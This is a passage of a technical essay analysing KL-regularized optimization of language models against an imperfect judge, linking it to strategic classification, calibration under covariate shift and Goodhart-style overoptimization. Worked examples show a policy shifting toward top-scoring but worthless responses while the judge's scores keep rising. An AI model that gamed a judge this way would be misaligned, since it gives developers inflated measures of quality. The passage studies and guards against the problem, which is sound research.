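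The average cost follows from the mean of the winning total. In step 2 the weights sum to 1, so the winning total averages γ and the average of g(x) is −βγ. In step 4 the weights sum to Z, so r(y) − g(y) averages β·log Z + βγ at the chosen response. Adding the average of g(x) gives

average of [ r(y) − (g(y) − g(x)) ] = β·log Z.

The left-hand side is the average score minus the average cost, so

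average cost = E[r(y)] − β·log Z = β·KL(π⋆‖π0).

The last step uses the identity KL(π⋆‖π0) = E[r]/β − log Z from the discussion of bounded scores. Agents who bear the cost of their own moves therefore end up with the same distribution, total cost and net gain as the KL-regularized policy, whatever the judge's scores are.

The political example confirms this. Let D be an agent's private cost of the neutral response minus that of the left-leaning one. An agent chooses the neutral response exactly when the reward gap exceeds D, so the share of agents with D below d is the share that chooses it when the gap is d, which is F(d) = e^d/(9 + e^d).

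| Extra private cost of the neutral response, D | Share of agents | Choice at a reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 10.0% | Already at the neutral response |
| 0 to 1 | 13.2% | Move |
| 1 to 2 | 21.9% | Stay |
| 2 to 4 | 40.8% | Stay |
| Above 4 | 14.2% | Stay |

At a gap of 1, 13.2% of the agents move. To find the average cost over the whole population, multiply each cost between 0 and 1 by its density and integrate by parts:

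F(1) − ∫ F(d) dd = 0.2320 − log( (9 + e)/10 ) = 0.2320 − 0.1586 = 0.0734,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Computing the divergence directly gives the same number: 0.768·log(0.768/0.9) + 0.232·log(0.232/0.1) = 0.0734. The agents who move pay about 0.56 each on average for a gain of 1.

Small shifts have a low total manipulation cost because the cost grows with the square of the gap G. Near D = 0 the density of agents is 0.09, so a small gap moves a share of about 0.09·G. These agents each incur a cost between 0 and G, or G/2 on average, so the total is about 0.045·G². Doubling the gap doubles both the number of agents who move and their average cost.

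The entropy bonus is the amount by which the population lowers its average cost because each agent can pick a response for which its own private cost is low. Fosgerau and colleagues quote a result of the economist Daniel McFadden that, among agents who choose an option with choice probability q, the Gumbel number for that option averages γ − log q. This average is higher for rarely chosen options because they attract mainly agents with an unusually low private cost for them. Averaging over all options gives γ + H(π), where H(π) is the entropy bonus.

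No other assignment of these agents reaches the same final distribution at a lower cost. Any distribution π that gives every response positive probability is the exponential tilt for some judge, namely r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π0(y)). For that judge, every assignment that ends in π has the same average score, so one that cost less than β·KL(π‖π0) would give a higher net gain than letting each agent make its own best choice, which is impossible. β·KL(π‖π0) is therefore a transport cost for a population whose members differ in their private costs as well as in their starting points. The earlier proof does not apply here because this population has infinitely many types of agent, and an average of infinitely many kinked functions can be smooth.

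The result depends on the Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, cite proofs that a random-utility model, which adds random noise to each option's payoff, produces the logit formula only if the noise is Gumbel. They add that nobody has a clear economic or psychological justification for assuming this distribution. This hardly matters for training, since the trainer chooses the penalty and the Gumbel costs follow from it. But it counts against treating the KL penalty as a model of how people manipulate features. Applicants whose private costs were normally distributed would respond somewhat differently.

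The KL penalty also requires the Gumbel numbers to be independent. An agent whose lowest-cost answer is "Canberra" is then no more likely than other agents to have a low cost for "It's Canberra", beyond what that answer's reference probability implies. Fosgerau and colleagues relax this assumption by replacing Shannon entropy with generalized entropies, one for each distribution of the noise. Correlated noise can represent options that share features. A trainer who wanted paraphrases to count as small changes could start from a penalty based on correlated noise, but its optimum would generally no longer be the exponential tilt.

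### Shared costs and private costs

The costs g(y) − g(x) in this population have the same form as the book costs, except that each agent has its own g. Hardt and colleagues assume one cost function for everyone. They call a cost separable if

c(x,y) = max{ 0, c2(y) − c1(x) },

where c2 depends only on the destination and c1 only on the starting point, and where every value of c1 is also a value of c2, so that every agent has at least one free option. The book costs are the special case in which c1 and c2 are the same function, g. Another special case is a linear cost, for which an agent pays a fixed rate for every unit by which it raises a feature and can lower features for free. The class matters because it makes the best classifier simple to describe and to compute. It is also a building block for other costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that any cost function on a finite set is the minimum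 of several separable ones, although it may take as many as the square of the number of points.

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, object that separable costs are unrealistic, because for any two sets of features x and z, at least one of the moves from x to z and from z to x must be free. Their proof starts from the fact that staying put costs nothing, which means c2(x) ≤ c1(x) for every x. Add this inequality for x to the same inequality for z and rearrange:

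[ c2(z) − c1(x) ] + [ c2(x) − c1(z) ] ≤ 0.

The two brackets cannot both be positive, so at least one of the two moves costs zero. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of two students, one with average grades of 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and the other with the reverse. Each would have to make an effort to look like the other, but no separable cost can be positive in both directions.

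Linear costs can fail more dramatically. Suppose raising either of two features by one unit costs 1, lowering either one offsets the cost of raising the other, and the classifier gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. An agent can then raise the first feature by 10 and lower the second by 10 at no cost, which raises its score by 20 − 10 = 10. By repeating this, any agent can pass at no cost. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows that this happens whenever the classifier is not exactly aligned with the cost, and reports that the spam experiments therefore used a linear cost for training but a mixture of costs for evaluation.

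Private costs largely avoid the objection. Any single agent could move from a higher-cost response to a lower-cost one at no cost, but each agent starts at its lowest-cost response, so every move available to it has a positive cost. An agent that starts at the left-leaning response incurs a cost to reach the neutral one, as does an agent that starts at the neutral response and moves the other way. The two students fit this pattern, since each is already where her own abilities make it easiest to be.

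Other work on strategic classification falls between shared and private costs. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives each group of agents its own separable cost, made up of one function of the destination and another of the starting point. Sundaram and colleagues let agents differ in how much they value acceptance, and some may even prefer rejection. They mention rules for who could get a COVID-19 test early in the pandemic. People with paid leave tended to want a test, while some people on lower incomes without leave feared losing pay if they took one. In the population that reproduces the KL penalty, every agent is in effect a group of its own. Results that depend on a shared cost, including the simple form of the best classifier, therefore need a new proof before they apply to a KL-regularized policy.

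### Followers with a temperature

Some work on Stackelberg games already uses a follower that responds smoothly. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader, such as a ranger planning patrols, who faces a follower of limited rationality, such as a poacher. The follower maximizes its expected reward plus 1/η times the entropy of its strategy, where 1/η is the temperature, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η·reward). At a high temperature the follower acts almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the best action.

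This follower is a special case of the KL-regularized one. If π0 gives N responses equal probability, every response has a surprisal of log N, so KL(π‖π0) = log N − H(π). Apart from the constant log N, the penalty is then just the entropy bonus, and β is the temperature. Conversely, a KL-regularized policy behaves like a follower with temperature β whose payoff for each response is r(y) + β·log π0(y). Theorems about followers with a temperature can therefore apply to KL-regularized policies if they allow for this change in payoffs.

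*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that picking the largest of several values after adding Gumbel noise of scale σ gives logit probabilities with temperature σ. So in the population with private costs, the temperature β measures how widely those costs vary. A high temperature can arise even if no agent makes mistakes, because the agents may have very different costs. We cannot tell from the final distribution alone whether agents make mistakes or differ in their costs.

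The leader in the work of Bergerault and colleagues does not know the follower's rewards and has to infer them from its behaviour. They prove that in some games, observing responses to one fixed strategy is not enough, even with unlimited data, because the follower's rewards depend on what the leader does. A judge designer is in a better position. She sets the scores herself, and the surprisal prices are the same under every judge. Rearranging the odds formula gives

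log[ π0(y2)/π0(y1) ] = log[ π⋆(y2)/π⋆(y1) ] − [ r(y2) − r(y1) ]/β.

So if training reaches the optimum and she knows β, she can recover the reference odds of every pair of responses from the exact response to a single judge.

Related work derives the same formula from the cost of information. Matějka and McKay study a decision-maker who does not know the payoffs of several actions but can learn about them at a cost. With a suitable measure of information, the probability of choosing action i is proportional to P0(i)·exp(v(i)/λ), where v(i) is its payoff and λ is the unit cost of information. (Their λ corresponds to β, not to optimization pressure.) The formula has the same form as the exponential tilt, but here P0 is the overall probability of choosing each action before learning anything, which the decision-maker determines as part of the solution, rather than a fixed reference.

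This matters when the options change. In one of their examples, one action yields 0 or 1 depending on the circumstances, and a second always yields 1/2. If the bad circumstances are likely enough, the decision-maker always takes the second action and learns nothing. Adding a third action, with a large gain in one case and an equally large loss in the other, makes it worthwhile to investigate. The decision-maker will then sometimes discover that the first action is the good one, so its probability rises from zero. This cannot happen with a fixed reference policy. If a new response takes its reference probability proportionally from the existing ones, their weights in the tilt shrink and the new response adds its own weight to the total, so the probability of every existing response falls.

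### Splitting a response in two

The red-bus, blue-bus problem is a classic test for models of choice. Matějka and McKay recount it from a 1960 review by the economist Gerard Debreu. A traveller is equally likely to take a bus or a train. The bus company then paints half its buses a different colour, which the traveller doesn't care about. The standard logit model treats the red bus, the blue bus and the train as three equally good options and gives each a probability of 1/3, although intuitively the train's probability should stay at 1/2.

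The same problem could arise for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose we split the neutral response into two copies that differ only by a space at the end, each with a reference probability of 0.05 and a score of 2. Each copy has a weight of 0.05·e² in the tilt. These add up to the original 0.1·e², so the neutral answer keeps its total probability of 0.232. Each copy is half as likely under the reference policy as the original response, so its penalty term, β·log(1/reference probability), is higher by β·log 2. But splitting the neutral answer's probability over two responses also raises the policy's entropy by 0.232·log 2, and the larger entropy bonus exactly offsets the higher penalties.

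The population with private costs also passes the test. Each agent now has two Gumbel numbers for the neutral answer, one per copy, and uses the copy with the lower cost. *A* Sampling* (2014) explains that the maximum of independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, whose location is the logarithm of the summed weights. Two copies with weight 0.05 therefore give an agent the same distribution of costs as one response with weight 0.1. The same share of agents moves, and the average cost remains 0.073.

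A follower with a temperature but no reference policy fails as a model of a KL-regularized policy because its behaviour depends on how the modeller counts the options. Suppose the temperature is 1, the neutral response scores 2 and the only other response scores 1. The follower gives the neutral response with probability 0.73, but splitting that response into two identical copies raises their combined probability to 0.84. The same split would not change a KL-regularized policy's behaviour as long as the copies' total reference probability equalled that of the original response.

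The surprisal of individual responses can overstate the score advantage an answer needs when it can be phrased in many ways. Suppose a wrong answer has a reference probability of 0.9, and the correct answer has a thousand phrasings with a probability of 0.0001 each. Any single phrasing would need a score advantage of about 9.1β to become as likely as the wrong answer. But if the judge gives all thousand phrasings the same score, they need an advantage of only about 2.2β for their combined probability to match the wrong answer's, the same as one response with a probability of 0.1.

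### Who moved where

In the population with private costs, 13.2% of the agents move from the left-leaning response to the neutral one, and none move the other way. These agents never move to a response with a lower score, because they would bear a cost and score worse. But other populations have the same totals before and after. For example, if every agent draws a new response from π⋆ regardless of where it started, 0.9·0.232 = 20.9% move to the neutral response and 0.1·0.768 = 7.7% move away from it. The net shift is again 13.2%, although more than a quarter of the agents have moved.

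For a language model, which account applies depends on how the developer samples responses. If she draws one response before training and one after, using fresh random numbers each time, she gets pairs like those in the second population. If she uses the Gumbel-max trick with the same Gumbel numbers for both draws, she gets pairs like those in the first. The reference policy, the judge and β are the same in both cases.

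The difference affects Jury's accuracy because, in the classification game, the label belongs to the starting point. Suppose agents deserve acceptance if they started at the neutral response, and Jury accepts everyone who ends there. With private costs, Jury's only mistake is accepting the 13.2% of agents who moved there, so its accuracy is 87%. If agents draw again at random, Jury wrongly rejects 7.7% of agents and wrongly accepts 20.9%, so its accuracy falls to 71%. For a policy, true quality belongs to the response the user receives, so the average of u(q,y) is the same in both populations.

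## What optimization does to a judge's accuracy and calibration

Publishing a classifier makes acceptance less informative. In the book example, 20% of households buy enough books to be accepted. If 30% already owned enough before the school announced its rule, the share of accepted households that deserve a place falls from 100% to 60%. Optimizing a language model against a judge need not make the judge's scores less informative. If the policy is the exponential tilt, a given score on any single prompt is as informative after optimization as before. This is not generally true when we pool several prompts.

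### How fast the pass rate rises

Take a judge that only passes or fails responses, with a reward gap of G between the two scores. Write p for the reference policy's pass rate on a prompt and P for the optimal policy's. Summing the tilt formula over the passing responses and over the failing ones, then dividing, gives

P/(1 − P) = [ p/(1 − p) ] · exp(G/β),

or, in logarithms,

log( P/(1 − P) ) = log( p/(1 − p) ) + G/β.

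Optimization adds G/β to the log-odds of passing for every prompt. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives the same rule for scores of 0 and 1. However, trained models depart from this rule, and problems with equal pass rates before training can have very different pass rates afterward.

With a reference pass rate of 1%, the odds of passing are 1:99. A G/β of 3 multiplies those odds by about 20, raising the pass rate to 17%, and a G/β of 5 multiplies them by about 148, raising it to 60%.

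| Reference pass rate | G/β = 1 | G/β = 3 | G/β = 5 | Gap at which half of responses pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% | 2.2β |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 4.6β |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 13% | 6.9β |

The last column comes from setting P to one half. The left side of the log-odds rule is then zero, so

G = β·log( (1 − p)/p ).

The same formula applies to a single response with reference probability p, if the judge scores it G above everything else. When p is small, each tenfold drop in p adds about 2.3β to the gap needed to raise the response to a probability of one half. If a designer has to keep scores between 0 and B, G cannot exceed B. When B/β is 5, no response with a reference probability below 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.67%, can reach a probability of one half.

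The log-odds rule raises the pass rate on every prompt where the reference policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, unlike the all-or-nothing cut-off in the game of Hardt and colleagues. The relative increase is larger where the reference pass rate is lower. At G/β = 5, a pass rate of 50% roughly doubles, while a pass rate of 0.1% grows 129-fold.

### What a score means on one prompt

Call a response good if its true quality meets some standard, and let a(s) be the share of good responses among those with score s under the reference policy. A judge is calibrated if a(s) = s, so that 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are good. When scores are on another scale, a(s) still tells us what each score means.

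For a fixed prompt, the tilt multiplies the reference probability of every response with score s by the same number, exp(s/β)/Z. After optimization, the share of good responses at that score is therefore

[ Σ over good y of π0(y)·exp(s/β)/Z ] / [ Σ over all y of π0(y)·exp(s/β)/Z ],

where both sums include only responses with score s. The common factor cancels and leaves a(s). This derivation is ours and uses nothing beyond the tilt formula. It does not require a good judge: if only 10% of passing responses were good before optimization, 10% will be good afterwards.

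A decomposition in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) helps to explain the result. For a pass/fail judge, the KL divergence splits into

P·log(P/p) + (1 − P)·log( (1 − P)/(1 − p) ) + P·K1 + (1 − P)·K0,

where K1 is the divergence from the reference among passing responses alone, and K0 is the same among failing ones. Favouring one passing response over another increases K1 without raising the score, since the judge scores both alike. The optimal policy therefore keeps K1 and K0 at zero. The derivative of the remaining terms with respect to P is the difference between the new and old log-odds, and setting β times this difference equal to G gives the log-odds rule again.

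The classic game predicts something different, partly because its labels belong to the original features. Its prediction would differ even if the labels belonged to what the judge sees, because agents with the same costs choose the passing response that costs least to reach. Suppose 1% of responses pass, of which 80% are sound and 20% are wrong but convincing. Moving from a failing response costs 1.5 if the new response is sound and 0.5 if it is wrong but convincing. If passing adds 1 to the reward, every failing agent moves to a wrong but convincing response, and the sound share of passing responses drops from 80% to 0.8%. A KL-regularized policy keeps that share at 80% however strongly it is optimized.

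Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can still fall. Suppose 2% of the failing responses in this example are good. Under the reference policy, the judge is right 98% of the time, mostly because it correctly fails bad responses. At G/β = 5, 60% of responses pass, a fifth of them wrongly, and accuracy falls to 87%. The false-positive rate, the share of bad responses that pass, rises from 0.2% to 23%. A developer who measured this rate before training and relied on it afterwards would underestimate it by a factor of more than 100.

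Optimizing against a judge changes its error rates on good and bad responses, but not the probability that a response with a given score is good. Doctors, by contrast, usually treat a medical test's error rates among sick and healthy people as fixed, and adjust the meaning of a positive result to how common the disease is. Average true quality can still fall under optimization if responses with the highest scores are less often good than those with middling scores.

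### Pooling prompts

Developers rarely calibrate a judge for one prompt. They label responses to many prompts and compare scores with frequencies across the whole collection. Suppose the collection has two equally common prompts. On the easy one, the reference policy passes 50% of the time and 90% of passes are good. On the hard one, it passes 1% of the time and 10% of passes are good. The pooled share of good passes is

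(0.50·0.9 + 0.01·0.1) / (0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 0.88.

At G/β = 5, the pass rates become 99.3% and 60.0%, and the pooled share becomes

(0.993·0.9 + 0.600·0.1) / (0.993 + 0.600) ≈ 0.60.

| G/β | Pass rate, easy prompt | Pass rate, hard prompt | Hard prompt's share of all passes | Good share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 2% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 4% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 15% | 78% |
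| 5 | 99% | 60% | 38% | 60% |

The shares for the individual prompts stay at 90% and 10%, but the mix changes because passes on the hard prompt become 60 times as common and passes on the easy prompt only twice as common. With unlimited pressure, everything passes and the pooled share falls to 50%.

An ordinary judge can produce this pattern. Suppose it passes 90% of good responses and 1% of bad ones on every prompt. On a prompt where half of the reference policy's responses are good, the judge passes 45.5% of all responses, and 99% of those it passes are good. On a prompt where one response in a thousand is good, it passes 1.1%, and only 8% of those are good. Rare passes tend to be mistakes because 1% of the many bad responses outnumbers 90% of the few good ones.

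Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a judge's calibration on the policy's own answers while training one small model on mathematics problems. Both work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze it. Over 25,600 answers, its expected calibration error (the average gap between score and success rate across ten score bins) was 0.074. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the success rate throughout the 100 training steps. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average score of 0.28 against a success rate of 0.17. The success rate at a given score therefore depended on the difficulty of the problem, as in the two-prompt example.

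Calibration held steady in the main run, but we can infer little from this about strong optimization pressure. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and β was 0.001, so at the exact optimum the odds between a top-scoring and a bottom-scoring answer could change by a factor of e^1000. Training stopped far short of that, with accuracy on a held-out test rising from 72.2% to 76.8%, a change of about 0.24 in log-odds.

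The same score can also correspond to different accuracy in different subjects. Before calibration, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in mathematics and 74% of the time in programming. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it cannot spot every way the code would fail. If optimization produced many more high-scoring programs than high-scoring proofs, the accuracy of high-scoring answers across both subjects combined would fall.

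### Calibration that survives pooling

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift: the mix of cases changes, but the chance that any particular case is good stays the same. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that a developer can approximately restore calibration by weighting each labelled case by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, if she knows that ratio. For the exponential tilt, the ratio is

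exp( r(q,y)/β ) / Z(q),

and she can estimate Z(q) by sampling from the reference policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses weights of this kind to correct the training of the judge itself.

Weighting gives the right answer on average, but the estimate can be very noisy. In the two-prompt example at G/β = 5, a pass on the easy prompt gets a weight of about 2 and a pass on the hard prompt a weight of about 60. If the developer labels 500 responses to each prompt, she can expect only five passes on the hard one, and those five labels will determine 38% of her estimate.

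The formula for the weights also shows which kind of calibration needs no correction. Group together all responses, from whatever prompts, that share both a score and a value of Z. Optimization multiplies all their probabilities by the same number, so the share of good responses in the group stays the same. For a pass/fail judge with a failing score of zero,

Z = 1 − p + p·exp(G/β),

so prompts with the same reference pass rate have the same Z. A judge that is calibrated separately at each reference pass rate therefore stays calibrated under any pressure, even if it is wrong about individual prompts. We derive this condition from the tilt, but it belongs to a wider theory.

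A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on many overlapping groups at once. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) summarizes earlier proofs that such a predictor remains calibrated under covariate shift when the family of groups is large enough. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the family only has to contain a good approximation to the frequency ratio. The ratio here depends only on the score and Z, so a judge designer who knows the policy will be a tilt needs far fewer groups than one who must prepare for any change.

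### Wide bins and second judges

The result for a single prompt concerns exact scores, but developers usually check calibration in bins, which can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of the responses in the top bin score 0.82, and 98% of them are good. The other half score 0.98, and 82% of them are good. The average score is 0.90 and 90% of the responses are good, so the bin looks calibrated. With β = 0.04, optimization multiplies the odds of the higher score by e^(0.16/0.04) = e⁴, or about 55, so 98% of the responses in the bin now have that score. The average score rises to 0.98, but only 82% of the responses are good.

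A judge that turns a detailed score into a pass/fail verdict can have the same problem. Training the policy on the score changes the mix of responses that pass. The mix stays the same if the developer trains only on the verdict.

Calibration can also fail if a developer optimizes against one judge and then relies on another, for example because the first is cheaper to run. The tilt depends on the training judge's score, so if two responses get the same score from the deployed judge but different scores from the training judge, optimization favours the one with the higher training score.

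*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the tilt makes a trait more common exactly when the reference average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses with the trait than among those without it. Applied to the responses that pass the deployed judge, this condition determines whether the share of good ones rises. Suppose 90% of them are good, and the training judge scores all the good ones at 1. Of the bad ones, it scores 95% at 0 and 5% at 3. The good responses have a much higher average score, 1 against 0.15, and at λ = 1 their share rises from 90% to 93%. But as λ increases, the exponential gives more weight to the few bad responses that score 3, and the good share falls to 76% at λ = 2 and 31% at λ = 3. A test done only under light pressure would suggest that optimization makes the deployed judge's passes more reliable.

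### Guarantees of human agreement

Some methods come with a proof that an AI judge will agree with people at a chosen rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, consider a judge that compares two responses and gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold t. If it is less confident, it escalates the comparison to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the procedure abstains. The user chooses an error tolerance α and a failure probability δ. The theorem states that

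Pr[ verdict agrees with the human preference | confidence ≥ t ] ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data.

Jung and colleagues set t using human preferences for a few hundred comparisons. They start t near 1 and lower it in steps. At each step they count the disagreements among cases above the threshold and use the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They keep the last threshold before this bound exceeds α. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI assistants, they set a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1. The procedure gave verdicts on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

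The proof assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the judge will later evaluate. Jung and colleagues also tested the procedure when this assumption fails, by calibrating on responses from some models and testing on responses from others. The procedure still met its target in more than 90% of splits at every level they tried. This is reassuring for a developer comparing new assistants, but the test did not include a model optimized against the judge.

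The two-prompt example shows what could go wrong with such a model. Suppose the judge compares each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from another model, and is confident only when it prefers the policy's response. A pass is then a confident verdict, and a good pass is one that people agree with. On reference responses, people agree with 88% of the confident verdicts, so the procedure could certify the threshold for a target of 80%. After optimization at G/β = 5, they agree with 60% at the same threshold. The theorem is still correct, but the new cases no longer come from the distribution it assumes.

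If both responses in a comparison come from the optimized policy, agreement can fall even on a single prompt. Optimization multiplies the probability of a pair by

exp( [r(y1) + r(y2)]/β ) / Z²,

which depends on the sum of the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's confidence depends on their difference. Among pairs with the same difference, optimization therefore favours those in which both responses score highly. If people find such pairs harder to tell apart, they will agree less often with verdicts of the same confidence.

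More recent methods refine the procedure but still rely on a representative sample. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two results to cancel any preference for the response shown first. At a target error rate of 10%, they observed rates of 9.7% to 9.9%. Their proof requires calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two responses by first making a shortlist, and it also models labelled cases as draws from one unknown distribution. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives uncertain cases a second evaluation before abstaining and bounds the error rate with exact binomial limits. These limits apply to the population from which the labelled sample was drawn, and an optimized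 policy produces cases from a different population.

A stricter guarantee would still hold under the exponential tilt when the policy's responses face a fixed comparison. The designer could require agreement of at least 1 − α separately for every combination of score and Z that she accepts. Optimization changes how common the combinations are, but overall agreement is an average of their agreement rates, so it stays at least 1 − α. In the two-prompt example with a target of 80%, she would accept verdicts on the easy prompt and escalate those on the hard one, and agreement would stay at 90% under any amount of optimization pressure. This guarantee requires a larger calibration set. At a reference pass rate of 1%, she needs about 10,000 responses to find 100 passes to label.

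The designer can avoid relying on the tilt formula by collecting new labels on the optimized policy's outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends this for every new policy. The paper uses "transport failure" for cases where the prompts stay the same but a new policy writes in a way that changes the relation between score and quality. The error in a policy's average calibrated score equals the average difference between true and predicted quality, so a small labelled sample is enough to test for it. In the paper's experiment with 4,961 prompts, calibration carried over to three new policies but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose true quality was 0.31 lower than predicted. That figure does not measure the effect of optimization, because an unhelpful policy is not a tilt toward higher scores.

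Landesberg and Narayan warn that a test of the average can miss errors that cancel, and they suggest checking separate ranges of the predicted score when this matters. A simple check can still catch a large failure. In the two-prompt example, 100 labelled passes from the optimized policy would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a fall from 88% to 60%.

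## When more optimization lowers true quality

Raising the optimization pressure always raises the judge's average score, but at some point it may start to lower average true quality. This can happen on a single prompt, even though the average true quality of responses at each score stays the same. Whether true quality rises or falls depends on the covariance between score and quality among the responses the policy currently produces.

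### The covariance rule

Leave the prompt out of the notation and write the exponential tilt at pressure λ as

π(y) = π0(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ).

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to λ. The term log π0(y) is constant, λ·r(y) contributes r(y), and log Z(λ) contributes

Z′(λ)/Z(λ) = Σ π0(y)·r(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ) = E[r],

which is the average score under the current policy. The probability of a response therefore changes at the rate

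dπ(y)/dλ = π(y)·( r(y) − E[r] ).

Responses that score above the current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by u(y) and summing over responses gives

dE[u]/dλ = E[u·r] − E[u]·E[r] = Cov(u,r).

Substituting r for u gives dE[r]/dλ = Var(r), which is never negative. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a special case of this calculation, in which the tilt is by true quality.

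True quality thus rises with λ while its covariance with the score is positive and falls when the covariance is negative. The covariance is computed under the current policy, so its sign can change as λ grows.

| Score | Reference probability | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0999 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The last row might consist of responses with a useless phrase that happens to get top marks. The formulas above give the following results.

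| λ | Probability of top score | Average score | Var(r) | Average true quality | Cov(u,r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.56 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 3.76 | 3.8% | 1.95 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 2.10 | 0.14 | 0.78 | −0.09 |
| 7 | 52.2% | 2.52 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 2.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Quality peaks at λ ≈ 3.76 and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising. A developer would see little sign of this in the reference policy's responses. The correlation between score and quality among those responses is 0.997, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no top-scoring response.

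With several prompts, the policy tilts separately on each one, so the rate at which average quality changes is the average of the within-prompt covariances between score and quality. The correlation across pooled responses can be positive even when optimization lowers quality. Suppose an easy prompt has two equally likely responses, with scores of 8 and 9 and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8. A hard prompt also has two equally likely responses, with scores of 1 and 2 and qualities of 0.2 and 0.1. Across all four responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96. But on each prompt the better response has the lower score, so any optimization lowers quality.

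### Scores that keep their meaning

In the four-score example, responses that score 2 have quality 0.9 and responses that score 3 are worthless, before and after optimization. As optimization pressure rises, more of the policy's responses score 3.

Let a(s) be the average true quality of responses with score s. Since the tilt leaves a(s) unchanged on a single prompt, Cov(u,r) equals Cov(a(r),r) at every λ. For two independent draws from the policy, with scores r1 and r2,

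2·Cov(a(r),r) = E[ (a(r1) − a(r2))·(r1 − r2) ].

If a(s) never decreases as s rises, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative. Quality on a single prompt can therefore fall only if responses with some higher score are worse on average than responses with some lower score.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. If average quality never decreases as the score's rank rises, the expected quality of the selected response never decreases as N grows. If average quality rises to a single peak and then falls with rank, the selected response's expected quality follows the same pattern as N grows. They also show that a fault confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of responses has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. In the four-score example,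 the chance of drawing at least one top-scoring response is only 1% when N is 100, but 63% when N is 10,000.

The classic game differs because labels depend on the original features. With the school's cutoff still at 100 books and a price of 0.04 per book, a fifth of households buy enough books to pass, and accuracy is 80%. If the price halves, every household with at least one book can afford to pass. If 30% of households deserve a place and all the others own at least one book, accuracy falls to 30%. Cheaper books can only add errors here. Lowering β also reduces the penalty for movement, but in the four-score example this raises quality from 0.29 to 0.83 before further reductions lower it.

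### Errors unrelated to quality

Another way to describe an imperfect judge is to write the score as true quality plus an error, r = u + e. The covariance rule then becomes

dE[u]/dλ = Var(u) + Cov(u,e).

Suppose that quality u and error e are independent under the reference policy. Since the reward is r = u + e, the factor exp(λ·r) splits into exp(λ·u)·exp(λ·e), so u and e remain independent under the tilted policy. Cov(u,e) therefore stays at zero, and average quality keeps rising with λ as long as quality varies at all. The policy also shifts toward responses with errors that raise the reward, which uses some of the KL divergence without improving quality, but the error does no other harm.

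*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states a theorem for the case where quality and error are independent and light-tailed, which means roughly that extreme values become rare at least as fast as under some exponential distribution. If quality also has no upper limit, then average quality under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The factorization also requires Z to be finite. If the error is normally distributed, it adds a finite factor to Z at every λ. If the probability of an error above t falls like exp(−t/b), Z is finite only while λ is below 1/b. As λ approaches 1/b, quality rises toward the value it would have under a tilt by quality alone at λ = 1/b. Once λ reaches 1/b, no optimal policy exists. Gui and colleagues find that quality under best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows, when true quality is bounded and errors follow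 a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail.

### Errors that favour bad responses

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good (u = 1) and half are bad (u = 0), and that errors are normal with mean zero but larger for bad responses. Call the error variances v1 for good responses and v0 for bad ones. The average of exp(λ·e) for a normal error with variance v is exp(λ²·v/2), so the log-odds of a good response change by

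λ − λ²·(v0 − v1)/2.

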